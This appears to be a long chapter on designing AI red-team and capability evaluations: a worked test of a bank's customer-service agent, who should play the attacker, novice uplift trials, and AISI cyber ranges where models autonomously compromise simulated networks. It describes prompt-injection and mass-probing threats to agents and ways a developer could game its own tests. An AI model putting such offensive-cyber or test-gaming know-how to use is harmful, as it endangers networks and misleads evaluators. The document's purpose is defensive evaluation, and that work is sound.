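| Reconnaissance (studying the target) | 7 | 19% |
| Weaponisation (preparing malware and other tools) | 9 | 36% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 10% |
| Installation | 2 | 3% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6% |
| Actions on objectives (such as stealing data) | 5 | 18% |

If AI cuts the cost of one phase of an attack, the total cost falls by the same fraction multiplied by that phase's share of the total. Halving the cost of weaponisation would make the average attack 18% cheaper, while halving the cost of exploitation would save only 5%. Rodriguez and colleagues found that existing tests covered exploiting vulnerabilities extensively but covered too little of reconnaissance, avoiding detection and keeping access to a network.

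These shares are rough because they come from ten people at one company, and SolarWinds alone raised the average for the last phase from 11% to 18%. The researchers also chose attacks that did exceptional damage, so the shares may not apply to ordinary crime. Even a cheap phase can stop an attacker who lacks the skill it requires.

Testing a single phase means giving the model whatever it would have gained in the earlier ones. The EU regulation allows something similar, called a "leg-up", when testers get stuck. For example, the bank might give them access to an internal network so they can continue. Leg-ups save time, but they limit what the test can show, because a model that does well in every phase separately may still fail to connect them, as GPT-5.6 Sol's results suggest.

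### A worked example with 20 expert-days

Suppose a small team has 20 expert-days to test a bank's customer-service agent, which can look up accounts, change contact details, reset PINs and order new cards. Every number in this example is invented. The team considers three threats. In an account takeover, a fraudster uses stolen personal details to impersonate a customer. In a hidden-instruction attack, someone gets the agent to reveal other customers' data by planting text in a document it will read. In the third threat, which is speculative, an attacker's AI holds thousands of conversations at once to learn the agent's weak points, then uses them against many accounts.

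| Threat | Yearly loss if the agent always gives way | Chance that attackers try it this year | Guesses at how often the agent gives way | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account takeover | £2 million | 90% | 10–60% | £0.9 million |
| Hidden instructions | £5 million | 30% | 10–50% | £0.6 million |
| Mass probing by AI | £20 million | 5% | 5–75% | £0.7 million |

The score is the product of harm (the loss), plausibility (the chance) and uncertainty (the width of the range of guesses). For account takeover, that is £2 million × 0.9 × 0.5, or £0.9 million, which is the difference in expected loss between the team's most pessimistic and most optimistic guesses. Uncertainty raises the score because a test is most useful when nobody knows how it will turn out. If everyone expected the agent to fail, the bank should repair it before paying for a test.

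Account takeover ranks first, but the ranking is uncertain. If the chance of mass probing were 10% instead of 5%, its score would double to £1.4 million and it would rank first instead. Nobody has good evidence for either figure, so the team sets aside two days to explore mass probing and spends the rest on account takeover. It allows three days for the threat model, four for building a copy of the bank's system with fake customers, seven for the attacks, three for judging the results and one for the report. The attacks take 35% of the total time, about the same share as in Ofcom's estimate.

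| Part of the specification | Content |
|---|---|
| Actor | A fraud group that buys stolen personal data and has no help from inside the bank |
| *s* | 1 if the agent changes the customer's phone number, resets the PIN or sends a new card to the fraudster, otherwise 0 |
| *D* | 50% phone-number changes, 30% PIN resets and 20% new cards, as in the bank's past fraud cases |
| *C* | Public chat only; the attacker knows the customer's name, birth date and address but not the bank's internal rules; £20 of stolen data and up to three ten-minute conversations per customer, with one success enough; the bank's usual monitoring switched on |
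| Claim | A group with these means would take over fewer than 10% of the accounts it targeted |

A fraud analyst plays the attacker against 60 fake customers, attempting 30 phone-number changes, 18 PIN resets and 12 new card requests. Each attempt takes 45 minutes, including notes, so the full set takes 45 of the 56 working hours in seven days. The team can check most of the results automatically, because *s* depends on changes to the bank's records.

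If the true success rate were 10%, the analyst would succeed against six customers on average, and against one or none only about 1.4% of the time. One success or none would support the claim at the usual 95% confidence level, but two would fall just short. With six successes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 20%. The team couldn't use its result to rank the agent against those in FraudBench, because *s*, *D* and *C* were all different there and the agents faced each attack only once.

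The test leaves a lot uncovered. The group might find it easier to phone the call centre and deceive a human employee, the kind of route that Sinha and colleagues say AI red teams overlook. The team doesn't test insiders, attackers who know the bank's rules, or anyone who keeps trying after a third conversation. It also doesn't learn whether the bank's payment checks would stop a thief who had taken over an account. The team spends no time on hidden instructions, and its two days on mass probing might reveal a weakness but wouldn't produce a meaningful success rate.

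The specification is also flawed because an agent that refused every request would pass perfectly while being useless to customers. Pai and Xian therefore also consider whether an agent still serves a comparable honest customer. The team could do the same by having 20 honest customers make similar requests. At ten minutes per customer, this would take less than four of the 11 spare hours.

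## Who plays the attacker: standing teams, outside experts, crowds and novices

The fraud analyst in the bank example can play a criminal convincingly because studying fraud is the analyst's job. Few AI evaluators have such a person available. They may have engineers who know the model well but have never attacked anything, enough money to hire a specialist for a week, or a crowd of volunteers of unknown ability. Armed forces and nuclear regulators have made similar choices for decades, and official inquiries have recorded some of what went wrong.

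### What a permanent opposing team adds

In autumn 1972 the US Air Force activated a squadron to play the enemy in training. Losses in air combat over Vietnam had been high, and pilots had been practising against colleagues who flew the same type of aircraft. Nellis Air Force Base's *64th Aggressor Squadron* describes the programme as a direct result of those losses. Captain Danielle Kangas, the squadron's chief of training, said in a Nellis news article that its pilots have to become experts on the threats the country faces, teach combat squadrons about them and "accurately replicate" them. Pilots who played the enemy only occasionally would have less time to keep up with a rival's equipment and tactics.

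The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) found that some part-time attackers lacked the tactics of a well-trained enemy. Since 1982 it has tested power plants with mock assaults, in which a group tries to reach and damage the equipment that protects the nuclear fuel. In the 1990s the attackers were police officers or guards, some of them from the plant under attack. The NRC noticed the problem during trial exercises at 14 plants after September 2001. The NRC (2004) told a watchdog group that these attackers had appeared to do their best. But guards mostly train to defend, so the NRC wrote new standards that called for "offensive, rather than defensive, skills".

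An AI company that asks its engineers to spend an afternoon attacking a chatbot should expect something similar. The engineers may try hard, but they get little practice at attacking systems from building them.

Permanent teams can also carry work over from one test to the next. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, pays red teams to attack US military networks during exercises, most of which last a week or two. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*, which covers fiscal 2023, describes a second group of red teams that stay on the networks longer and look for subtler weaknesses. They then hand their access to the team that plays the enemy in the exercise. The exercise team might otherwise spend much of its time breaking in.

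DOT&E also found that military commands almost always did better in later assessments, because each assessment ended with recommendations. Some of that improvement may come from defenders learning what these particular testers look for, which would help less against a new enemy.

Skilled attackers are hard to keep. In the same report, DOT&E said that military red teams had lost many of their experienced operators and would need many years to recover. DOT&E was still asking for more trained people to act as aggressors in *Test and Evaluation Resources*, from its fiscal 2025 report. If the Pentagon has this problem, a small AI evaluator will too. A two-person team could lose half of what it knows when one member resigns, so it's worth writing down every attack the team tries, including the ones that fail.

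A permanent team can also become too good. *NRC's Oversight of the Force-on-Force Program* (2006), by the NRC Office of the Inspector General, reports that in 2003 the nuclear industry objected to using a single attacking force. The industry argued that the force would improve until it exceeded the "design basis threat", the official description of the attackers that plants must be able to defeat. The objection was reasonable, although the industry had an interest in facing weaker attackers. People who have spent three years attacking one company's chatbots are a poor stand-in for a first-time fraudster. The NRC responded by reviewing the attackers' plans before each exercise. An AI red team can similarly check its methods against the threat model and leave out anything the chosen attacker wouldn't know.

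### When a guard company supplied the attackers

The NRC considered employing its own attackers. It would have needed 40 full-time staff with special operations or security training, and its chairman thought that hiring and training them could take up to a year. It decided to let the industry provide the attackers instead. In June 2004 the industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, gave the contract to Wackenhut, a security company that already guarded about half of the country's nuclear power plants.

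Wackenhut therefore had a commercial reason to attack its own guards gently. A campaigner said the company could easily "throw" an exercise. NRC officials also wondered whether it would attack plants guarded by competitors harder than those it guarded itself.

The industry promised that the attackers' manager would report to Wackenhut's chief executive instead of the head of its guard business, that the team would include guards from competing firms, and that nobody would attack their home plant. About a third of the team did come from other companies. The Inspector General considered these steps reasonable but concluded that nobody could guarantee complete separation between attackers and defenders, or be certain that they weren't exchanging details of the planned attacks. The promises were also voluntary, and the NRC could not enforce them.

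The Inspector General found no rigged exercises. The NRC chose the targets, approved the attack plans, watched the exercises and decided the results, and the Inspector General thought its inspectors' precautions were probably enough to detect irregularities. In 2003 the Energy Department had offered to supply more independent attackers, probably through a Wackenhut subsidiary that guarded no nuclear power plants, but NRC staff left the offer out of the options paper they gave the commissioners.

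The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found problems that a more independent attacking force would not have solved. GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) reports that in one exercise, a lapse in protecting the attack plan may have improved the guards' performance. GAO also examined how the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had revised the design basis threat, which defines the attack that plants must be able to defend against. NRC staff dropped some weapons from their proposal after the industry objected, partly to the cost of defending against them. NRC officials said further analysis of intelligence had changed their minds, but GAO thought the process made it look as if the industry had influenced the definition of the threat.

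An AI developer that writes the threat model for a test of its own product has the same conflict of interest, even if it hires outsiders to carry out the attacks. It could also pass the test by blocking the exact requests it knew were coming.

Since 2005, US law has required the NRC to reduce conflicts of interest that could affect these exercises. Industry bodies still manage the two attacking teams, and NRC inspectors and advisers from US Special Operations Command oversee them. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* counts 33 exercises in 2025, and the defenders succeeded in 30. That result could mean strong defences or weak attackers, and outsiders can't tell which unless they trust whoever ran the exercises.

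Once the current three-year cycle ends, the NRC will stop running these exercises and instead observe one that each plant runs for itself, according to its *Staff Requirements* (2026). NRC staff had wanted inspectors to run two exercises per visit, but the commissioners kept the number at one. The staff argued in *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) that a single exercise may end quickly or test only one narrow line of attack.

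The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* says the wider set of changes will preserve the goals of security inspection with about half the resources. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) objects that the change removes an independent check that Congress ordered after September 2001. NRC inspectors will still observe the mock attacks, but the plants will organise them. NRC staff say that, despite two decades of improvement, exercises still reveal weaknesses that inspectors can't see by reading security plans.

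The NRC's division of work between 2004 and 2026 is probably the most useful part of this history for an AI evaluator with little money. The NRC let the industry supply the attackers, which was the expensive part, but chose the targets and made the final judgement itself. A developer could do much the same by using its own staff as attackers and having someone outside the product team choose the goals and judge the results.

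### Who attacks AI systems now

Large developers employ their own red teams, which can test a product before release with access that outsiders rarely get. But these teams work for the company that wants to sell the product. Microsoft deals with this partly by having its red team only find problems, while the product teams fix them.

Government institutes don't depend on a developer's fees. AISI has its own red team and pays others to run studies, including RAND's hacking trial, described below. But an institute without legal powers still needs developers to give it access, which could make it reluctant to upset them.

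Contractors such as Irregular bring skills that a developer or institute may not need all year. A milder form of the Wackenhut problem can arise here, since a firm that wants another contract has some reason not to embarrass its client. The client could reduce that risk by agreeing before the test that the firm may publish its findings.

### What Microsoft learned from over 100 products

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest account of a developer's permanent team. Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, and by October 2024 the team had completed more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. Bullwinkel and colleagues draw eight lessons from these operations.

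A red team first works out what a system can do and where people will use it. It then considers the harm that could result and works back to the ways an attacker could cause it. The same model poses much greater risks when it summarises patients' records than when it helps with creative writing. A small model may be unable to interpret some elaborate attacks, so testing it against them would probably waste time.

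The team's second lesson was that simple, handwritten attacks often worked as well as or better than research attacks that use a model's internal parameters to calculate an input that will make it misbehave. This helps teams without much computing power, because the calculations need a lot of it. Most attackers also can't get the parameters of a commercial model. The claim rests on the team's experience and on other researchers' study of web pages that had got past a phishing detector, not on a controlled comparison. But it fits the complaint by Majumdar and colleagues that academic attacks are more sophisticated than real ones.

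Third, Bullwinkel and colleagues distinguish red-teaming from safety benchmarks, which other teams at Microsoft run. A benchmark can compare many models cheaply on known harms. Red-teaming takes more human effort, but it can find kinds of harm that no benchmark covers.

The fourth and fifth lessons are about the balance between software and people. Microsoft's team had too many products to test everything by hand, so it built a tool that generates and scores attacks. But it still needed specialists to judge answers about medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, and people who know other cultures to judge what counts as harmful there. When the team tested one family of models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English, the models' refusals in English carried over surprisingly well to the other three languages, though the team was less sure about languages with less training data. Team members also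 need to be able to stop when the material becomes too disturbing.

The sixth lesson is that harms such as bias and offensive content are common but hard to measure, partly because people disagree about what counts. These harms can also occur without an attacker, and Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user gets it by accident than when someone has worked to produce it. The team therefore sometimes plays ordinary people, including users in distress, a role that a talented hacker may play badly.

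Seventh, AI products have the weaknesses of ordinary software as well as new ones. In one video-processing application, the team found a well-known kind of security flaw in an outdated component. Testers who knew only how to attack language models could have missed it.

The last lesson from Bullwinkel and colleagues is that securing an AI system is never finished. They don't think anyone can make a system completely secure, so they aim to make attacks cost more than they are worth. They recommend repeated rounds of attack and repair, which Microsoft used on its Phi-3 models. A permanent team suits this work because the same people can check whether an earlier repair worked, whereas a contractor hired for one week will usually have left before the repair is ready.

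A company team published these conclusions about its own work in January 2025, when far fewer AI products could act for long periods without supervision. The advice about choosing people and targets is probably less outdated than anything about particular attacks.

### Competitions and bug bounties

A competition can attract far more people than an evaluator could hire. In NeuroGrid, a 72-hour hacking contest run by the training company Hack The Box, teams faced 36 challenges in nine areas of security. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that 958 human teams and 120 teams using AI agents attempted at least one challenge. Paying one person from each team for ten hours at $100 an hour would have cost more than $1 million.

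About 73% of the AI teams finished at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the human teams. AI may not have caused the whole difference, because teams chose whether to enter with AI, and those that did may have been more skilled or committed to begin with.

Reports of the contest also disagree about who benefited most. According to Help Net Security, AI teams' advantage in the share of challenges solved was largest among lower-ranked teams. SecurityBrief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that elite AI teams produced up to 4.1 times as much as their human counterparts, while less-skilled teams had weaker outcomes. The reports may use different measures, such as the share of challenges solved and the amount solved in a given time. Either way, contest rankings are a poor guide to how AI affects beginners, because a low-ranked team may contain experts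 who had little time.

A bug bounty is an open offer to pay outsiders for each flaw they report. It appeals to organisations with small budgets because they pay only when someone succeeds, although they also need staff to screen the reports. When no reports arrive, the organisation can't tell whether its system is secure or nobody competent tried. A competition is more informative if the organisers record failed attempts as well as successful ones.

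Participants in both tend to choose the targets they enjoy or expect to be paid for. That can produce attacks the organisers would never have considered, but the participants' goals may be very different from those in the threat model, so a competition's success rate is weak evidence about a particular criminal group. Both methods are better suited to safeguard tests than to capability evaluations, since a developer would be unwise to give thousands of strangers a dangerous model with its protections removed.

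### Novices in a biology laboratory

For some threats, the realistic attacker is a novice. One of the main fears about AI is that it will give people skills they would otherwise need years to acquire. Evaluators need real novices to test this, because an expert pretending to be one will notice wrong answers that a novice would follow. An uplift study compares how well novices do with and without AI.

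*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025 to work on five tasks, including growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus commonly used in research. The tasks were a harmless model of how someone might build a virus from its genetic sequence.

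The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models' safety classifiers, which screen for dangerous content, were switched off. Everyone first received four hours of training in using AI. Participants got no laboratory instructions and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group had produced them.

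The main measure was how many people completed all three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people succeeded that the results are compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6.

Other measures suggest that AI gave some help. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier. Four of the tasks were divided into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group got that far. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. They chose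 this pooled analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned.

The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than expected. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the central tasks. If AI doubled the 6.6% success rate, a new trial would need at least 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase with the same kind of test.

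Few evaluators could afford that. The 153 participants averaged 37 sessions each, about 22,600 hours in total. Hong and colleagues paid them by the hour, with a bonus for finishing the study, but don't report the rate. At $20 an hour, the top rate Anthropic once paid its crowdworkers, wages alone would have been about $450,000. Recording progress through each step is a much cheaper way to get more information from the same people.

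The trial was also easier than a real attempt in some ways, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project. But they couldn't study outside the sessions or ask anyone for help, and a determined person might work for longer than eight weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst that leading models could enable.

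The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI developers, was one of the funders and had a representative on the trial's advisory board. The researchers say funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. The researchers also registered their main measure before the trial began, which would have made it hard for anyone to choose a more convenient one later.

### Novices and hackers at RAND

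RAND ran a similar trial for hacking, commissioned by AISI, between September 2025 and January 2026 (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). Half of the 157 participants had access to AI, and the rest formed a control group. The participants ranged from novices to people with technical backgrounds, and the models included OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Each of the three attack chains covered a complete attack, and almost nobody finished the harder ones, with or without AI.

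On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants, but most of the differences in completion were not statistically significant. Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain, so AI may have helped mainly by getting them started and keeping them motivated. Among participants who finished a challenge, those with AI were 2.2 times faster, but this comparison excludes everyone who failed, and the difference wasn't significant either.

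Half of the people using AI ran into refusals, and 40% of those needed at least three follow-up requests. RAND therefore measured both what the models could do and how much their safeguards got in the way. That is realistic for a beginner with an ordinary account, but it could understate the danger from one using a model without safeguards, which is closer to what Hong and colleagues tested.

RAND then repeated the challenges with AI agents (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). It used two models from the 4.6 generation with Claude Code, a program that lets Anthropic's models run commands on a computer. The agents solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. In the earlier trial, participants with chatbots almost always failed the harder challenges, even with eight hours to work on them.

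Despite the title, Sperisen and colleagues describe no novices in the second study. The researchers operated the agents themselves. They say their prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking and that they stepped in only when a process got stuck. It is reasonable to infer that a beginner could do the same, but researchers know when an agent has stalled or really succeeded, and some beginners might struggle to install the software. A small trial in which actual novices used the agents would quickly settle whether beginners can do this, since each challenge takes less than an hour.

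In one case a model also used progress that another model had left on the target. RAND points out that real attackers could exploit earlier break-ins in the same way. Testers should therefore reset the target between runs, or the second model will look faster and cheaper than it is.

### Why these studies disagree with benchmarks, and how fast they age

By mid-2025, leading models were outscoring experts on some biology benchmarks but made no clear difference to how many novices finished the laboratory work. Both results can be correct. Experts write benchmark questions in precise technical language, and the model only has to answer them. A novice has to work out what to ask, notice when the answer is wrong and do the work by hand. In the DNA task, models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group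 but was about as likely to request the right ones.

Many of the novices may also have got less out of the models than they could have. Four in ten never uploaded an image, although a photograph of the cells might have helped a model diagnose a problem. However, people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, weren't significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows the hand movements.

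A benchmark can therefore overestimate what a beginner would achieve with AI, while a trial can underestimate what they would achieve with more practice. In hacking, agents have removed much of the gap between benchmark results and what beginners can achieve, because agents can carry out the attack themselves. They can't yet do most laboratory work, so I expect the biology result to stay accurate for longer than the hacking result.

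 Newer models and laboratory automation could still change it.

Both trials began to go out of date before they were published. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model during the laboratory trial, and the researchers gave participants access to both, so the AI group's tools changed partway through. The results appeared six months after the last session. RAND published its trial in May 2026, but its follow-up describes what agents could already do by April.

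The challenges and the results from people without AI stay useful for longer. RAND could interpret the agents' performance because it already knew how people had done on the same tasks. An evaluator with a small budget could pay for one careful human trial, then rerun the challenges on each new model. The computing for a rerun cost RAND less than $20. This works only while the challenges remain hard enough and their solutions stay private.

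### Choosing an attacker on a small budget

The ratings in this table are judgements based on the examples above, since nobody ran the options side by side on the same system.

| Attacker | Cost | Skill | Breadth | Independence | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | Salaries all year | High, and improves with practice | Whole product, but few people | Weak unless outsiders choose goals and judge | High while staff stay |
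| Government institute | High for the state | High | Limited by its priorities and access | Strong, but needs developers' cooperation | High while staff stay |
| Contracted specialists | A fee for each test | High | Whatever the contract covers | Moderate, since the client pays | Moderate |
| Competition | Low per participant | Very mixed | Wide | Strong if an outsider runs it | Low, as the entrants change |
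| Bug bounty | Low until someone succeeds | Unknown | Wide, but participants choose | Moderate, since the developer decides what to pay for | Low |
| Novice trial | Very high | Low on purpose | A few tasks | Strong if judges don't know who had AI | Low, as novices learn |

Novices are the hardest attackers to reuse because they are no longer novices after eight weeks in a laboratory. Each new trial therefore needs new people.

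The programmes described here don't show how small an attacking team can be and still be useful. The EU's rules for bank tests legally require at least three people, but that minimum isn't an experimental result. For a narrow test such as the one on the bank's customer-service agent, two people could probably manage. One would practise attacks regularly, and the other, from outside the product team, would choose the goals and judge the results. They could hire a specialist for a few days when the subject required it. One person working alone can still find a serious flaw, but if that person chooses the goals, carries out the attacks, judges the results and finds nothing, the developer has little reason to feel reassured.

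## Simulated networks and active defenders

Few organisations would let an AI model attack a network they depend on, so evaluators use cyber ranges, which are simulated networks they can break, reset and attack again. Every range leaves out much of what a real network contains, and these omissions can greatly change what a successful attack means.

### What makes a range realistic

AISI's early hacking tests relied heavily on capture-the-flag tasks, because a program can grade them by checking for the hidden string. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about the institute's own work, Ghanem (2025) explained why it was moving on to ranges. A typical puzzle runs on a handful of Linux containers, which are lightweight substitutes for full computers. The containers are all visible to each other, so one quick scan shows the attacker the whole network. There are few false trails, and usually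 no defender is watching for attacks.

Company networks are harder to explore. Firewalls separate groups of machines, so an attacker who takes over one machine still has to find a way to the next group. Some machines run Windows and others run Linux. A clue on one machine, such as a PDF that reveals the layout of another part of the network, may be useful only somewhere else. Ghanem thinks human puzzle-players would find much of this exploration boring, but evaluators can use it to see where models get stuck.

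AISI chose to run complete virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software, on powerful physical servers rather than add firewall software to its containers. Containers would have made it difficult to include Windows or realistic monitoring.

Testers can also choose to plant a route to the target, as AISI did in its earlier ranges. This lets them give credit for each step, but it also makes the attack easier, because a weakness that the model finds probably leads toward the target. Without a planted route, a model can waste hours on a weakness that doesn't help it get there.

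Patching (installing updates that fix known flaws) changes the skill that a range tests. On an unpatched network, a model may only have to recognise and exploit a published flaw, while on a fully patched one it has to find a new flaw, a careless setting or a password. Real users and old equipment usually create more of these openings, because people reuse passwords and forget about machines, but users can also notice and report that something is wrong.

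Monitoring adds little realism if nothing happens when the attacker sets off an alarm. Ghanem said a model's ability to avoid detection was "probably the first thing that I want to check". The simplest penalty would be to end the run after a serious alert. Testers with less time could record the alerts and work out afterwards which attacks a security team might have stopped. That would be cheaper than paying a defender, but the model would have no reason to avoid detection.

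Good ranges are scarce partly because the people who can build them are busy defending real networks. Many existing ranges train people on one particular weakness. Software can generate ranges by combining stock weaknesses, but Ghanem says it struggles to scatter clues that fit together. Evaluators can also buy a range. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* advertises dozens of ready-made scenarios as well as custom ones, and quotes AISI thanking the company for designing and building the ranges used in AISI's earlier research.

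### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's first widely reported range, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a small company. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, from surveying the machines to taking over the whole network. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. On average, it completed 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. If AISI had counted only full takeovers, Opus 4.6 would have looked no better than a model that couldn't complete the first step.

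AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April because it got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so the failure was weak evidence about whether it can attack industrial equipment. Testers could avoid this problem by also running a version that starts the model next to the industrial equipment, much as EU bank testers use leg-ups.

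AISI then received a newer version of Mythos Preview. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that this version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. A rise from three successes to six in ten attempts could easily be due to chance, but no model had completed Cooling Tower before. A name such as "Mythos Preview" can cover versions with different abilities, so evaluators need to record which version they tested.

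Neither range had active defenders. In April, AISI warned that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they could no longer show differences between the best models. It said it would work on ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. Its next major range had stronger protections but still had nobody responding to attacks.

### Zero Energy

In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, the hardened range it built with help from SpecterOps and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The network has separate domains for corporate work, management and research, each with its own accounts and administrators. Staff use a single login for several services, and administrators do their most sensitive work on a dedicated computer. The network signs or encrypts its internal traffic,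 and its machines run security software.

The models started on an attacker's machine with a connection to the network but no login for the company's domains. AISI told them only the goal, which was to recover the research administrator's scrambled password. According to Help Net Security, the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

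GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. Its median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. Engadget reports that the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed. Mathur explains that an infrastructure fault cut short its twelfth run.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, but it might still fail sometimes, even on this network. If its true success rate were 78%, it would have about a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. Rates much lower than that are hard to reconcile with the result. For GPT-6 Astra, with 11 successes, the equivalent rate is 76%.

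AISI had wrongly predicted that no 2026 model would solve the range. Henry de Zoete told the Guardian that the institute had expected it to stay unsolved "for a lot longer". AISI found the rate of progress since April "striking", according to the Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*.

The failed prediction makes the result look more surprising than it was, though, because the misconfigured router gave the models a better start than AISI had intended. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that AISI's checks missed the error. The site also relays a summary saying that the NCSC's review had found no complete route to the target. Reviewing a design can't reveal a mistake that someone makes later when setting up the router. Before the first run, a tester could sit at the attacker's machine and list everything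 it can reach, which would take little time compared with five months of building.

The router error weakens the claim that the Astra models can break into a hardened network from outside. It does much less to explain why they beat Sol, which presumably benefited from the same error and still failed.

AISI reported the router error and many other limitations. The effects in this table are partly inferences, because nobody has repeated the test with each missing feature restored.

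| What Zero Energy lacked | Probable effect on the attack | What this does to the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| A security team or automated response | Easier, because alarms had no consequences | The result doesn't show whether the models could avoid detection or finish before defenders reacted |
| Some Windows protections, including one for stored login secrets | Easier, if the protections would have blocked a route the models used | The result may not hold for a company that has them switched on |
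| Updates issued from September 2026 onwards | Easier, if the models used a flaw that an update has since fixed | The result applies most clearly to companies that are slow to install updates |
| The intended starting position | Easier | The result concerns an attacker who already has a foothold, though no password |
| Cloud login and security services | Unclear | The result is weaker evidence about most organisations, which use such services |
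| Real users | Harder in some ways, because there was nobody to deceive, but easier in others, because nobody could report anything odd | The overall effect is unknown |
| Old equipment and forgotten accounts | Probably harder | The result may understate the danger to untidy networks |
| Internet access | Harder, because the models couldn't look anything up or download tools | The result may understate what a connected attacker could do |

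The network was also small, which probably made it quicker to explore but gave the models fewer possible openings.

The most important omission is probably the security team, because the attacks took hours. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run would fit between 5 p.m. and 9 a.m., when a small company may have nobody watching. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours, which would fit into a weekend. A company with staff on duty all night would have had at least five hours to stop even the fastest run, if its monitoring raised an alarm early and someone understood it.

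### Adding AI defenders

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) used AI models instead of people as defenders. The defending agents could change passwords, block connections, stop suspicious programs and cut off infected machines while another agent attacked. Claude Opus 4.6 was the attacker in all of these contests.

The researchers compared three ways of placing the defenders. They could put one defender on a single machine at an important point in the network, put a separate defender on every machine, or give one defender control of all the machines. They tried each arrangement on two networks from MHBench, an open-source set of ranges, and allowed 60 minutes per session. The attacker's score was the number of hidden strings it captured. These are the results with Opus 4.6 also acting as the defender:

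| Placement of defenders | 6-machine network | 30-machine network | Defenders' cost per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 | None |
| One on a single machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30, depending on the machine | $1.85 to $10.39 |
| One on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 | $11 on the small network, $63 on the large one |
| One in control of all machines | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 | $2.81 on the small network, $1.31 on the large one |

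A defender on only one machine helped little, because the attacker could use the same weakness on a neighbouring machine. Central control worked as well as putting a defender on every machine and cost much less. It is also realistic in one respect, since companies often manage their machines centrally.

But these defenders may have won by making the network useless. On the 30-machine network, they blocked incoming connections so broadly that every server became unreachable. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues measured captured strings and compromised machines, but not whether customers or staff could still use the services. The bank example has the same flaw, since an agent that refused every request would pass the security test. An evaluator could fix this by sending harmless requests throughout the attack and counting a defence as successful only if most of those requests still worked.

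The zeros also came more from quick repairs than from fighting off an intruder. On the 6-machine network, the central defender finished securing the machines within 3 minutes, while the attacker had needed 29 minutes to capture its first string when unopposed. A real company might take weeks to make such changes, because it has to check that they don't break anything.

### When the smaller defender failed

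Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also used two more elaborate ranges from the company CYBER RANGES. One simulates a technology company with about 20 machines, and the other simulates a healthcare provider and a government agency with about 15 machines in total. The defender started 30 minutes before the attacker and knew the network's layout and the administrators' passwords. Either Opus 4.6 or a smaller model, alias2-mini, played the defender.

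| Defender | Technology company | Healthcare provider and government agency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 machines compromised in 4 hours 11 minutes | 16 machines compromised in about 48 hours over several sessions |
| Opus 4.6 | 6 machines compromised in 12 hours 9 minutes | No machines compromised in 6 hours 53 minutes |
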